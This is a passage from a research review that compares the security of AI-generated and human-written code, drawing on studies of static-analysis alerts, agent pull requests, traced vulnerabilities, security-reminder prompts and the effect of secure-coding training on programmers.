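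The programmers also knew the rest of the project, while the models had only a description. A project may have its own function for running system commands safely. A programmer who knows about it will call it, and the analyzer won't flag the call. A model with only the description has to call the operating system directly, which can trigger an alert. Some of the extra command-injection alerts may come from this, and a coding agent that can read the whole project might avoid them.

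An alert isn't a confirmed vulnerability. Improta and colleagues argue that false alarms cancel out because the same rules apply to all four sets of code, but this holds only if false alarms are equally common in each set. Code that is harmless but resembles dangerous code triggers more of them, and DeepSeek-Coder's debugging statements could well be an example. The team checked a random sample of alerts and found no rule that systematically misfired, but it didn't estimate what share of the alerts an attacker could exploit.

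### Model-written code in real projects

Programmers often edit, test or discard model-written code, so the code that ends up in a project may be better than the model's raw output. In *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026), Mao, Zhao and colleagues examined code already in projects. They searched GitHub for comments in which developers credit a model, such as "generated by ChatGPT", and worked out which function or file each comment described. When they checked 100 functions and 100 files by hand, 87 of the functions and 98 of the files fitted the description.

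For each piece of AI code, the team then looked for human code of similar length in the same project and language, written before the project's first known AI contribution. Matching the length removes most of the denominator problem. Both samples are also code that a project had accepted, so the team was not comparing finished work with first drafts.

CodeQL, another static analyzer, raised 10.04 alerts per 1,000 lines of AI code and 13.56 per 1,000 lines of human code, a difference of 26 percent. About half of the human alerts and 45 percent of the AI alerts concerned unused variables and code that never runs, which rarely help an attacker. Without these alerts, the difference is roughly 16 percent. High-risk alerts were almost equally common, at 0.51 per 1,000 lines of AI code and 0.52 per 1,000 lines of human code.

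AI code had fewer high-risk alerts than human code in Python and Java, and more in C, which is almost the reverse of the pattern in the paired functions. The two studies used different analyzers and different mixtures of models, and developers had already filtered the code in one of them. Any of these differences could explain the disagreement, but it is risky to conclude from these results that models are generally safer than people in C, or more dangerous in Python.

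Developers who credit a model in a comment may also be unusual. They could be more careful than most, or labelling the code they trust least. They also don't choose which work to give models at random. The AI commits (saved sets of changes) were smaller than the human ones, and a lower share of them came in the 30 days before a release. If people give models less risky work, equal alert rates make the models look better than they are compared with human programmers.

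Mao and colleagues also found that AI code received more follow-up changes over the next 90 days and took longer to settle, mainly because of a minority of commits that people revised repeatedly. These changes could mean that the AI code had more defects or that people were still developing it.

Coding agents now also submit work themselves as pull requests, which ask a project's maintainers to review and merge a change. A public dataset called AIDev collects requests that agents opened, so it doesn't depend on comments in the code. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues, 2026) selected 675 requests that concerned security from 33,596 of these and ran Semgrep on each project before and after the change. Of the 675 changes, 104 (15.4 percent) added at least one alert. Over a third of the alerts were for inefficient text-matching patterns, which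 an attacker can use to make a program hang.

Maintainers' reviews don't seem to have filtered out changes that added alerts. The study's breakdown by outcome implies that 51 of the 354 merged requests (14 percent) had added an alert, compared with 29 of the 219 rejected ones (13 percent). Some maintainers may have recognised that an alert was a false alarm, but the figures still count against the idea that human review reliably catches agents' mistakes.

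A second study of the same dataset, *The Quiet Contributions* (Hasan, Rabbi and Zibran, 2026), found far fewer changes in security alerts. It examined 4,762 requests to Python projects that maintainers had merged or closed without comment. OpenAI's Codex had opened 4,557 of them. The number of security alerts in the project stayed the same in 98.5 percent of cases. However, much of the work had little to do with security, and a request that removed one alert and added another counted as no change.

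Neither study ran the same checks on pull requests written by people, so the 15.4 percent rate could be better or worse than a typical human contributor's.

### Reverts and bug fixes

If coding agents were introducing many defects, maintainers should have to undo their work more often. In *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, Khosravani and Mockus (2026) looked for signs of this in an archive of more than 180 million repositories. They identified agents by their accounts, the text they add to commit messages, the tags they add to developers' names, and the configuration files written for them.

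The amount of agent-written code that researchers find depends heavily on which trace they search for. In data up to autumn 2025, searching for Claude Code's own account found 28,154 commits, and adding its signatures in commit messages raised the total to 850,157. Codex had opened 814,522 of the pull requests in AIDev but left only 843 recognisable commits, because projects often merge its work in a way that erases the agent's name. Claude Code had opened only 5,137 of the pull requests. Studies of pull requests and studies of commits can therefore reach different conclusions just because they cover different agents.

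The census compares three agents with people working on the same projects.

| Agent | Agent commits later reverted | Human commits later reverted | Bug-fix ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 1.1% | 1.6% | 0.33 |
| OpenHands | 1.38% | 1.03% | 0.38 |
| Aider | 0.17% | 0.90% | 0.56 |

Khosravani and Mockus calculated the bug-fix ratio by checking, for each bug fix made by a person, who had made the previous change to the same file. If an agent makes 30 percent of a project's commits, it should by chance have made about 30 percent of those previous changes. A ratio of 0.33 means that it made only about 10 percent of them. All three ratios are well below 1, and people reverted the work of two of the three agents less often than human work.

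These figures are evidence against a general rise in defects, but not much evidence about security. The first version of `find_item` works for every ordinary customer, so nobody has a reason to revert it. The bug-fix ratio also leaves out any mistake that an agent later fixes itself. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) describes such a case, in which GitHub Copilot introduced a command-injection risk into a project called hysteria2 and a later commit, also made with Copilot's help, removed it. Khosravani and Mockus call the ratio their weakest evidence. Their archive lacks between 15 and 46 percent of more recent commits, so the previous change they find in it is often not the actual previous change.

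The code classed as human-written almost certainly includes some AI-written code. Copilot's configuration file appeared in 92,276 projects in the December 2024 data, but fewer than 0.5 percent of commits mentioned Copilot. *LLMVul* (2026), a dataset of AI-written functions in C and C++, relies on similar traces and cites an estimate that only about 2 percent of commits in production repositories credit an AI tool. Unmarked AI commits count as human-written, which makes the two groups look more alike than they are.

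### Published vulnerabilities traced to AI tools

A published vulnerability is more direct evidence of insecure code than an alert or a bug fix, because somebody has found and reported the flaw. Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* lists published vulnerabilities that originated in AI-written code. It recorded 78 between 1 May 2025 and 24 March 2026, 43 of them critical or high in severity.

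The lab's software takes the commit that fixed a vulnerability, finds the earlier commit that added the faulty lines, and checks that commit for the signatures of 40 AI tools. According to the methods page of Vibe Security Radar, a language model then checks whether the commit caused the flaw. One of the listed flaws was in OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant. The program had a list of people allowed to give it instructions, but it identified them by display name. Users can change their display names, so an attacker could gain access by adopting a name on the list. A static analyzer that searches for dangerous function calls would be unlikely to detect this flaw.

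The 78 cases make up about 0.17 percent of the 46,831 advisories the lab scanned. This figure doesn't measure the share of vulnerabilities that AI causes, because the software could trace a fix for only 24 percent of the advisories and didn't count AI code without a signature. Hanqing Zhao, a researcher on the project, told The Register (*Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*) that the true number was probably 5 to 10 times higher. OpenClaw alone had more than 300 advisories and appeared to be largely AI-written, but the lab could confirm only about 20 of them. Zhao's estimate extrapolates from projects like this one, so it may not hold for others.

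InfoSecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* gives 6 new cases of vulnerabilities in AI-generated code for January 2026, 15 for February and at least 35 for March, when the published data ended. The count could have risen because there was more AI code, even if that code was no less secure than before. Among projects with at least one recognisable AI commit, Khosravani and Mockus found that the AI share of commits grew from 1.6 percent in December 2025 to 6.7 percent in March 2026. People were also finding more vulnerabilities of every kind. A fair comparison would measure vulnerabilities per line in AI and human code of the same age, after people had searched both equally hard.

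### Trials of programmers with and without an assistant

Controlled trials avoid several of these problems. Two groups of people do the same tasks, one with an AI assistant and one without, and researchers examine everything they hand in. The researchers know which group wrote each piece of code, and none of it has been through years of fixes.

Two trials reached different conclusions about how much AI assistants affect code security. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2023) gave 47 people security-related tasks, such as encrypting text and adding records to a database. Those with an assistant wrote less secure code overall but were more likely to believe it was secure. Assistant users who trusted it less and put more work into their requests produced fewer vulnerabilities. In *Lost at C*, Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2023) asked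 58 students to program a shopping list in C. Students with an assistant produced critical security bugs at a rate at most 10 percent higher than those without one, which the team considered a small effect.

The difference may come from the tasks. Encrypting text safely depends on choosing the right method and settings, and an assistant that suggests an outdated method can mislead someone who doesn't know better. The shopping list task mainly required careful memory handling, and the paired functions also suggest that older models did this relatively well compared with people. The groups were small, so chance could also explain part of the difference.

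Both trials are now mainly of historical interest because they used early OpenAI models that completed code or answered short requests. A current agent can write a whole feature while the programmer reads only part of it. A programmer who believes the code is secure has less reason to read the rest, so the misplaced confidence that Perry and colleagues found could matter more now, even if the code is better.

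## Asking for security: what explicit requests change in programmers and in models

Asking programmers or models for secure code helps to show whether they lack a security norm or lack security knowledge. Researchers at the University of Bonn ran this test on programmers for several years, using password storage, a task in which the need for security ought to be obvious.

A website shouldn't store passwords in readable form, because anyone who copies the database could log in as any user. It should store a hash of each password, the output of a function that is easy to compute but impractical to reverse. At login, the site hashes what the user types and compares the result with the stored hash. An attacker with the hashes can still guess common passwords and hash each guess, so a good program also adds a salt, a random value that differs for each user, and uses a deliberately slow hash function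 such as bcrypt. Login works the same for users without any of these protections.

### Students, freelancers and company developers

Naiakshina, Herzog and colleagues (2017), in *Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong*, gave 20 computer science students eight hours to write the registration and login code for a social network. They told half the students to store the passwords securely and told the other half that the study was about the usability of Java frameworks. None of the ten students in the second group stored passwords securely. Some students understood password security well but didn't apply what they knew, while others knew very little and still wrote secure code.

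The team then added another 20 students. In *Deception Task Design in Developer Password Studies*, Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues report that 14 of the 20 students who were asked for security attempted it, compared with 2 of the 20 who weren't. Twelve of the 14 achieved some level of security, while the two who tried without being asked gave up and handed in insecure code. Copying had spread SQL injections from a flawed tutorial into other projects, but here all twelve students who succeeded had copied their security code from elsewhere.

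Of the 28 students who failed, 15 said they would have stored the passwords securely for a real employer. In *If you want, I can store the encrypted password*, Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (2019) tested this claim by posing as a photo-sharing company that had just lost its developer. They hired freelancers for €100 or €200 to finish the registration code, and asked some of them to store passwords securely. The table shows how many used any kind of hash in their first submission.

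| | Paid €100 | Paid €200 |
|---|---|---|
| Asked for secure storage | 5 of 9 | 8 of 12 |
| Not asked | 1 of 11 | 3 of 10 |

Asking for security made a statistically significant difference. Higher pay did not, but the groups were so small that only a large effect would have shown up. The table leaves out one of the 43 freelancers, who suspected the job was part of a study.

A hash alone is a low standard, because the team counted even MD5, an outdated function so fast that an attacker can try enormous numbers of guesses. The team also scored each program from 0 to 7, with 6 representing good industrial practice. The next table, compiled from the individual results, covers all 43 freelancers.

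| First submission | Not asked (22) | Asked (21) |
|---|---|---|
| Readable passwords | 15 | 3 |
| Reversible encoding or encryption | 3 | 5 |
| Hash, score below 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Hash, score of 6 | 2 | 5 |

The request nearly eliminated readable passwords, but most of the freelancers who responded to it used a poor method. Several used Base64, which rewrites data in a different set of characters without using a secret, so anyone can turn `cGFzc3dvcmQ=` back into `password`. Others encrypted the passwords with a key, often one based on the name of the website, so an attacker who obtained the key could recover every password.

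The team asked the 18 freelancers whose programs stored readable passwords to store them securely. Twelve then used a hash, but only four reached a score of 6. One called the job "a piece of cake" and added MD5 without a salt in ten minutes. By the end, 11 of the 43 programs had reached 6.

One weakness of the experiment is that mentioning security affected who took the job. At €100, 11 of 31 freelancers accepted when asked for secure storage, compared with 12 of 18 when not asked. Those who accepted the request for secure storage may have been more confident about security than those who turned it down, which would exaggerate the effect of asking. At €200 the acceptance rates were much closer, at 14 of 20 and 11 of 14, and asking still made a large difference to security.

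*Lessons Learned in Five Years of Conducting Security Studies With Software Developers* (Naiakshina, Danilova and Smith, 2022) reports that company developers did better than students and freelancers in a follow-up study, but the security of their code also depended on whether the researchers had asked for it. The company developers knew they were in a study, but that probably made little difference, because when the team repeated the freelancer experiment openly, the freelancers behaved much as they had when they thought the job was real.

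Giving programmers time to plan helps less than asking them for security. Hallett, Patnaik and colleagues (2021), in *Do this! Do that!, And nothing will happen*, asked 138 developers to write code for storing a password, without mentioning security. They told 61 of them to write a specification first, in any form they liked. On the Bonn scale of 0 to 7, these 61 averaged 1.03 and the other 77 averaged 0.47. The difference is statistically significant but small, and 34 of the 61 still scored zero. Writing a specification gives a programmer a chance to think about security, but it doesn't help much if the programmer leaves security out of it.

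### General reminders to models

Researchers can repeat the Bonn experiment on a model by giving it the same tasks with and without a security reminder, an explicit request for secure code. The simplest reminder asks for security in general terms.

General reminders did little for some earlier open models. *SecPI* (2026) reports results for four reasoning models on BaxBench, which attacks complete web backends. Between 7 and 18 percent of the applications were both working and secure, and the reminder changed each model's rate by at most half a percentage point. The published rates imply that the share of working applications also fell with the reminder, by between half a point and two points for each model. On the small tasks of CWEval, three of the models improved by 1.5 to 5.9 points and the fourth got 5.1 points worse.

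The same reminder lowered the scores of five of the six models tested even on ordinary programming problems where security was irrelevant. OpenAI's o4-mini, for example, solved 73.1 percent of them without the reminder and 69.0 percent with it.

Coding agents built on newer models respond much more strongly to explicit requests for security. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) contains 450 tasks built from 150 real vulnerabilities in seven programming languages. Each task requires an agent to fill in a missing function or to rebuild a file or a large part of a project. The task descriptions never mention security, and hidden tests check whether the result works and resists a real attack. The team ran four models on all the tasks twice, and the second time they added one sentence asking for code "free of any plausible vulnerabilities".

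| Model | Works, no reminder | Works, reminder | Works and is secure, no reminder | Works and is secure, reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 89.1% | 87.6% | 24.7% | 46.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% | 87.6% | 21.3% | 38.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% | 91.8% | 22.0% | 37.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% | 70.4% | 18.0% | 19.1% |

Three of the four models gained between 15 and 22 points with almost no loss of working code. These gains are far too large to be due to chance, and the user only has to add a sentence to get them. But even with the reminder, GPT-5.6-Sol produced code that worked but was vulnerable in 41 percent of the tasks.

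The exception, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, suggests that a reminder only helps a model that has the skills to act on it. Security experts examined 20 failed attempts by each model in the main tests and found that this model's code had the largest gaps in basic defences. It used the wrong versions of programming interfaces and included validation code that checked nothing. A lack of skill would also explain why the older open models responded weakly to reminders, although the tasks differ too much for a firm comparison.

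With the reminder, the three responsive models wrote working and secure code for about half of the tasks involving memory safety, file paths or deserialization (turning stored data back into program objects). Their success rate remained close to zero on tasks involving information exposure, in which a program reveals data it should withhold, and server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets a server to fetch an address that only the server can reach, such as a company's internal database.

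Wu and colleagues conclude that models lack secure-coding knowledge even when reminded, which may be too harsh for these two flaws. Whether a web page may show a customer's phone number depends on who the page is for, and a server that fetches web addresses may legitimately need to fetch internal ones. A model could have learned every standard defence and still have no information about what the owner wants to forbid. A sensible programmer would ask or choose a cautious default, but in the tests the agent had no one to ask.

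### Naming the flaw

Telling a model exactly which flaws to avoid separates these explanations better. If the code is still vulnerable, the model either couldn't write the defence or didn't follow the instruction. Vero and colleagues included such a prompt in BaxBench, alongside one with no security reminder and one with a general reminder. They regard the specific prompt as an upper limit on what prompting can achieve, because few developers could list every relevant flaw in advance.

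*Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (Farinha, 2026) reports that, in the published results, naming the flaws raised the share of Claude Opus 4.5's applications that both worked and were secure from 56.1 to 68.6 percent. Farinha repeated the comparison on BaxBench's 28 scenarios and added a condition in which the model received a list of security requirements, chosen from the task description without knowledge of the tests. Each cell below shows how many of the 28 applications worked, followed by how many both worked and were secure.

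| Model and framework | No reminder | Flaws named | Requirements given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, FastAPI | 26 / 17 | 27 / 23 | 21 / 18 |
| Opus 4.7 as an agent, FastAPI | 23 / 16 | 22 / 20 | 18 / 15 |
| Opus 4.7 as an agent, Flask | 24 / 18 | 18 / 15 | 19 / 16 |

In the first row, 9 of the 26 working applications were vulnerable without a reminder, and 4 of the 27 were vulnerable when the prompt named the flaws. For this model, naming the flaws cut the share of vulnerable working applications by a little over half. In the published results for the same prompt, a similar share of working applications was vulnerable, about 15 percent.

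A more precise reminder may not always be better. In the Flask results, naming the flaws reduced the number of working applications from 24 to 18, and the number that were both working and secure from 18 to 15. With one attempt at each of 28 scenarios, none of these differences is reliable by itself.

A less demanding approach is to have a language model work out the likely risks of a task and add them to the request, so the developer doesn't need to know which flaws to name. *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation* (2026) describes one such method, BRACE. On BaxBench, BRACE improved security in all three languages tested, most of all in Go, with a modest loss of working code. The request will still leave out any risk that the analysis misses.

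### Standing instructions

A reminder in a prompt only works if someone remembers to write it every time. Developers can instead put instructions for all of a project's tasks in a rule file, a text file that many coding agents read at the start of each session. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, publishes a guide with security instructions for such files, for example to use parameterised queries. Project CodeGuard, which Cisco released as open source in 2025, is a larger collection of security rules that developers can convert for use with several agents.

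The foundation's guide also recommends asking a model to criticise and improve its own code, but when Patir and colleagues tried this on a small Qwen model, it did not increase the amount of usable, secure code.

Farinha's list of requirements is a reasonable but imperfect stand-in for a rule file. A server selected the requirements for each task from a security manual, whereas a rule file usually gives an agent the same instructions for every task. Farinha wrote the manual and built the server, so the results need independent confirmation.

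The list changed the code. In the Opus 4.5 test, 16 of the 28 applications written with the requirements limited requests or resources, compared with none of those written without them. Farinha also tested the list on 59 short Python tasks from the DualGauge benchmark, where a language model judges the results. The share of programs that passed every security test rose from 44.1 to 78.0 percent, but the number that passed every functional test fell from 25 to 20. The number that passed both sets of tests rose from 12 to 18, which is encouraging but could be due to chance.

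On BaxBench, the list barely changed the number of applications that both worked and were secure, because stricter code failed more of the functional tests. One application would not start because the secret key in the test was only 11 characters long. Another required passwords of at least eight characters, but the test used `pass1`. A third rejected a login request because the test sent a name along with the email address and password, and the specification didn't list a name.

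Farinha blames the tests for these failures, and `pass1` is hard to defend. But real customers also have old passwords, and real programs also send undocumented fields. If a standing rule makes an agent reject them, the owner has a broken login page, even if the rule is good in principle. A project can avoid some of this by writing its rules to fit its existing software.

A list also can't cover everything. In one BaxBench scenario, an attacker could stall the server by sending text that a pattern-matching expression took a very long time to process. None of the 41 requirements returned for this task mentioned the problem. The model wrote vulnerable code both with and without the list, but avoided the flaw when the prompt named it. A longer list may not help, because the agent often received the requirements as a large saved file and read only part of it.

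### Teaching programmers what to ask for

People who prompt models can also learn to write better prompts. In *A Quasi-Experimental Developer Study of Security Training in LLM-Assisted Web Application Development*, Kharma, Sabbah and colleagues (2026) had 12 developers build part of a Java user-management system with GPT-5.2, first using whatever prompts they liked. The developers then received security training and a prompt template that asked them to state what the code should do, the language and framework versions, who should have access to what, how to check inputs and handle errors, and their security assumptions. Afterward, they built a second, comparable set of features from a clean copy of the project.

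Two of the researchers reviewed all 24 programs by hand. They gave each weakness four points if its severity was critical, three if high, two if medium and one if low.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Critical weaknesses | 24 | 5 |
| All weaknesses | 162 | 111 |
| Severity-weighted total | 432 | 267 |

The weighted total fell by 38.2 percent. Nine developers improved, two stayed the same and one got worse. This pattern is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.006), but the study can't show that the training caused it, because every developer did the untrained run first. By the second run they had already built a similar system with the same framework and the same model, so they might have improved without any training. Half of the developers did the two sets of features in the opposite order, which controls for one set being easier, but not for the effect of practice.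 A second group that did both runs without training would have shown how much practice contributed.

The reviewers also co-wrote the study, and they were judging the results of their own training. They used the functional tests only to confirm that they could evaluate a program, and didn't compare how well the features worked before and after. If the trained developers finished less or their stricter code broke something, the study would have missed it. Because the developers received the lessons and the template together, it is unclear whether the template alone would have worked as well.

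Weaknesses in access control fell from 30 to 14, and those in logins, passwords and account recovery fell from 47 to 26. Weaknesses involving cryptography and secret data barely changed, from 16 to 15, and those that let an attacker overload or abuse the system rose from 13 to 15. The improvement was largest where a developer can write down a decision otherwise unavailable to the model, such as which users may open which documents. Kharma and colleagues suggest that the other weaknesses depend more on framework defaults and on expertise that a prompt doesn't supply.

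### How much of the failure is in the request

The freelancers left passwords readable mostly because the request was incomplete, while what they did when asked for security mostly reflected a lack of knowledge. Of the 21 who received the request at the start, 18 tried to protect the passwords, and 5 of those 18 did it well. Many also believed that security was the client's responsibility. When the team asked for secure storage, one freelancer asked where the requirements mentioned password encryption.

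The experts who examined the failed attempts in Wu and colleagues' benchmark describe much the same behaviour in the model Kimi-K3. It treated the task description as complete and left out whatever the description didn't mention. In one task, which involved reading uploaded YAML files, it used a loading function that lets a file create arbitrary objects inside the program. Its code passed all 14 functional tests but failed all four security tests. Two other models used the safe version of that function without being asked.

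The reminder results give an estimate of how much asking for security changes the code models write. Without a reminder, GPT-5.6-Sol wrote working but vulnerable code in 64 percent of the tasks. A one-sentence reminder reduced this to 41 percent, a fall of about a third. The rate fell by about a quarter for GLM-5.3, a fifth for Qwen3.8-Max and less than a tenth for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. These falls are lower limits on what a complete request could achieve, since a general reminder leaves out most of what such a request would contain. Opus 4.5's improvement of more than half, when the prompt named the flaws, is closer to an upper limit, though it comes from a different benchmark and a handful of applications.

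Models, which passed 87 percent of Veracode's cryptography tasks without any reminder about security, seldom make the freelancers' typical mistake of choosing an outdated algorithm. They have more trouble recognising which protections a particular program needs. A reminder helps when the model can work this out from the code, as with a file path or the size of a buffer. If it depends on who will use the software and what they are allowed to see, someone has to give the model that information.

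A reminder also doesn't create a security norm. The freelancers who added hashing on request had first submitted code that stored passwords in readable form, and 14 of the 30 who said they stored passwords securely without being told had sent an insecure first version. A reminder doesn't change a model's weights, so the next user who forgets to include one gets the old behaviour. A rule file covers everyone working on a project, but somebody who already cares about security has to write it.

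## What secure-coding education changed in programmers

The usual way to get programmers to care about security and know what to do about it is to send them on a course. It is hard to tell whether this works. A course can raise quiz scores, but hardly anyone has checked whether the people who took it went on to write code with fewer vulnerabilities.

### Who gets trained

Most programmers seem to get no training in secure coding. In *Training Developers to Code Securely*, Ryan, Roedig and Stol (2024) analysed a survey of 962 developers in 59 countries. Only 381 (39.6 percent) said anyone had offered them training relevant to software security or privacy. When asked to describe it, 220 (22.9 percent of the sample) described training in secure coding, 40 described general advice such as how to spot phishing emails, 27 described privacy training, and 19 wrote about something else. The other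 75 left the answer blank, so the real share trained in secure coding could be as high as 31 percent. It could also be lower than 22.9 percent, because the team recruited people through social media, personal contacts and a conference talk, and developers who volunteer for a survey about secure coding are probably more interested in it than most.

Ryan and colleagues also listed features of good training, drawn from seven earlier papers. All seven recommend training that fits the languages and frameworks people use and that they can apply in their work straight away. Several recommend basing it on the mistakes a company's own developers make, continuing it through the year with mentoring, and making it interactive. Some imply that it should be compulsory, as it is at Microsoft, because otherwise people skip it when they are busy.

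Few of the 220 descriptions match this list closely. Training was at least slightly relevant in 160 of them, but only 33 clearly described anything interactive and 11 mentioned mentoring. Thirty-one people received training once a year or only once. Many answers were too short to classify, so these numbers are minimums. One developer had to read a document saying the company was focused on security, then sign that they had read it.

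The list comes from interviews and observation inside companies, so it describes what developers and security staff value. Ryan and colleagues found no data on which kinds of training lead to more secure code, though relevant, interactive training is probably better than an annual video.

### From quiz scores to real vulnerabilities

Quiz scores are the weakest evidence that training works. According to Dark Reading's *Study* (2013), the security firm Denim Group gave about 600 developers a 15-question quiz on secure coding, then a course and another test. The average score rose from 59 to 74 percent, or from about nine correct answers to about eleven. Most developers could recognise a cross-site scripting flaw before the course but couldn't say how to fix it, and those with more than seven years of experience scored no better than those with fewer than three.

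A security quiz also reminds people to think about security, which ordinary work doesn't. Some of the students in the Bonn password experiments could have passed such a quiz and still stored passwords in readable form when nobody asked for secure storage. The Denim Group developers reported that vulnerabilities in their applications fell by 70 percent after the course, but this is their own estimate, presented by the firm that trained them.

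More recent research can have the same limitation. *Enabling Secure Coding* (Amburi, Espinha Gasiba and colleagues, 2025) describes a workshop in which 18 industry developers looked for flaws in short programs, discussed them with a chatbot and then tried to fix them. The team recorded how the developers used the chatbot and what they thought of it, but not whether they wrote safer code back at work.

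Companies that sell training do publish figures from real work. SecureFlag's *Avoid reintroducing vulnerable code* (2024) reports a 21 percent fall in new security tickets and a 24 percent fall in time spent on security rework. Secure Code Warrior's *Trust Score reveals the value of secure by design upskilling initiatives* draws on more than 250,000 learners at over 600 organisations and credits training with reducing vulnerabilities. Both companies have a financial interest in these claims. Tickets can also fall because a company wrote less code or looked for flaws less carefully, and a company that buys training may well be improving other things at the same time. Ruling out these explanations would require a comparison with similar teams that had no training, however many learners the data covers.

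Independent evidence is scarce. Ryan and colleagues found no earlier work whose main purpose was to measure whether training makes code more secure, and side findings on this question in other studies are sometimes confusing. In one laboratory experiment they discuss, developers who had taken security classes wrote more secure code according to the text, but the table gives a correlation of −0.313, which would mean that their code was slightly less secure. Kharma and colleagues' trial of trained prompting examined the code itself but had no untrained group.

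The best evidence about ordinary work comes from a master's thesis, *OWASP Secure Coding Practices Checklist and Training* (Šmarjov, 2020), which studied a technology company with operations in Estonia. The company runs a bug bounty, which pays outside researchers for each vulnerability they report. It began training its developers in 2017 and introduced a checklist of 202 secure-coding requirements in 2018. Šmarjov examined 78 completed projects on the company's web application and, with help from 11 of the engineers in charge, traced the reported vulnerabilities to the projects that had introduced them.

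| | Projects | Projects with at least one reported vulnerability |
|---|---|---|
| Checklist completed | 45 | 10 (22%) |
| Checklist not completed | 33 | 15 (45%) |
| Lead engineer trained | 50 | 12 (24%) |
| Lead engineer not trained | 28 | 13 (46%) |

Šmarjov concludes that the checklist reduced every measure of vulnerability, while training significantly affected only the "distribution" of vulnerabilities, meaning whether a project had any reported. On that measure, training looks about as good as the checklist. Among the 25 projects with at least one report, those with a completed checklist had less severe vulnerabilities and cost the company less in payouts, while training made no clear difference to either.

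Developers' training scores did not correlate significantly with the number, severity or cost of the vulnerabilities in their projects. With so few projects, a weak correlation could easily have gone undetected, but the result gives direct reason to doubt that quiz scores show how securely developers write code.

These results don't prove that trained leads or completed checklists prevented flaws. The differences in the table are barely statistically significant, and teams that fill in a long checklist may be more careful to begin with. Because the reports end in December 2019, outside researchers also had less time to find flaws in later projects. This could account for some of the difference if trained leads and completed checklists were more common in those projects.

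Šmarjov also fitted a statistical model that includes the number of trained developers on each project and their share of the team. In this model, training everyone rather than nobody is associated with about 0.3 fewer reported vulnerabilities in a team of four, but about 0.3 more in a team of five. Adding a fifth person is unlikely to make training harmful. Šmarjov suggests that larger teams write more code, which leaves more room for flaws, and the model evidently doesn't separate that from the effect of training.

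### What trained teams still got wrong

The Build It, Break It, Fix It contests, the source of the evidence cited earlier on programmers' misunderstandings, are a much harder test than a quiz. Teams had about two weeks to build one of three systems: a tamper-proof log for an art gallery, a bank and cash machine that communicate over a network the attacker controls, or a database with rules about who may read what. They earned points for speed and features. Rival teams then received the source code and earned points by attacking it. Many competitors had just finished 24-week security courses, according to *Build It, Break It, Fix It Contests* (2020).

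So many competitors had taken the courses that the contests are not very good evidence of what the courses achieved. *Build It, Break It, Fix It* (Ruef, Hicks and colleagues, 2016) analysed 101 teams, only six of which came from outside the courses. In its model, the coefficient for training is positive (p = 0.086), which means that rivals were more likely to find a security bug in a trained team's code. Ryan and colleagues suggest the opposite, that a benefit from training may have narrowly missed statistical significance. With only six teams for comparison, the result is too weak to support either reading.

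Later analyses found no effect. An enlarged version of *Build It, Break It, Fix It* (Parker and colleagues, 2019) added a third contest, for a total of 130 teams. Its final model of security bugs left out whether a team had taken the courses, because including it did not improve the predictions enough. Votipka and colleagues also found no significant difference, and they think training and experience probably have a small effect at most. Ryan and colleagues object that teams from outside the courses may have studied security elsewhere, which would hide a real benefit. The objection is fair, so the contests are weak evidence about education in general. Programming language was much more clearly associated with security. The odds that rivals found a security bug were about 11 times higher for programs in C or C++ than for those in languages such as Java and Go.

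The contests are more useful for showing the mistakes people made even when they knew that security mattered. Votipka and colleagues found 182 vulnerabilities in 94 entries and sorted them by cause.

| Cause | Vulnerabilities | Entries affected |
|---|---|---|
| Slip in a sound defence | 39 | 20 (21%) |
| Misunderstood defence | 71 | 53 (56%) |
| Defence never attempted | 72 | 47 (50%) |

The 78 percent of entries with conceptual failures, mentioned at the start, combines the last two rows, but the two kinds of failure need different remedies.

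Slips call for testing, tidier code and code review rather than more lectures. One team gave each message to its bank a one-time number, so that an attacker couldn't record a withdrawal and send it again. The program checked each number against a list of used numbers but never added any to the list, so it caught nothing. The team obviously understood the attack, and a test that sent the same message twice would have exposed the mistake. Teams that kept their security checks in one place made about a third as many slips as those that repeated them. One team that repeated them had written its access checks four times, and when it found a mistake in one copy, it didn't correct the other three. Rivals exploited 38 of the 39 slips, which suggests that a colleague reading the code could find most of them too.

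Misunderstandings are harder to catch, because the team thinks it has already dealt with the problem. The most common one, in 26 entries, was using a fixed value where the defence needed an unpredictable one. Some teams, for instance, wrote the same password or encryption key into every copy of the program. Another team switched off a library's automatic check for tampering to make its program faster. The team mentioned only "per-page" protection in its note on the change, so it may have believed that a check on the whole file remained. Teaching could help here if it covered the particular library in detail. An expert's review or a library that is harder to misuse could also help.

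The most discouraging result for educators is how many trained teams left out necessary defences. Votipka and colleagues checked the lecture slides and found that the courses had covered every defence the contest required. Only three of these teams left out something as obvious as encryption, but 33 (55 percent) left out at least one less intuitive defence, such as protection against someone altering encrypted data. Some may have run out of time, but many had probably heard of the defence and didn't think of it when they needed it.

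Repeating the lecture may not help these teams much. A prompt at the right moment is more promising, and a checklist provides one. This might explain why the checklist in Šmarjov's company did at least as well as the training, although Šmarjov didn't examine which kinds of flaw it prevented. Votipka and colleagues suggest more practice like the contest's, in which people have to build a defence and then find out how it failed.

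### The pull of examples

Programmers may hear a principle in a lecture months before they need it, but they find example code right when they need it, and that code already works. Suppose an app can't connect to a server because it can't confirm the server's identity, and the programmer searches for the error message and finds two answers. One explains how to set up a valid certificate, which takes an afternoon, and the other turns off the identity check in three lines. The second removes the error at once and passes every functional test, but it lets anyone who controls the network impersonate the server.

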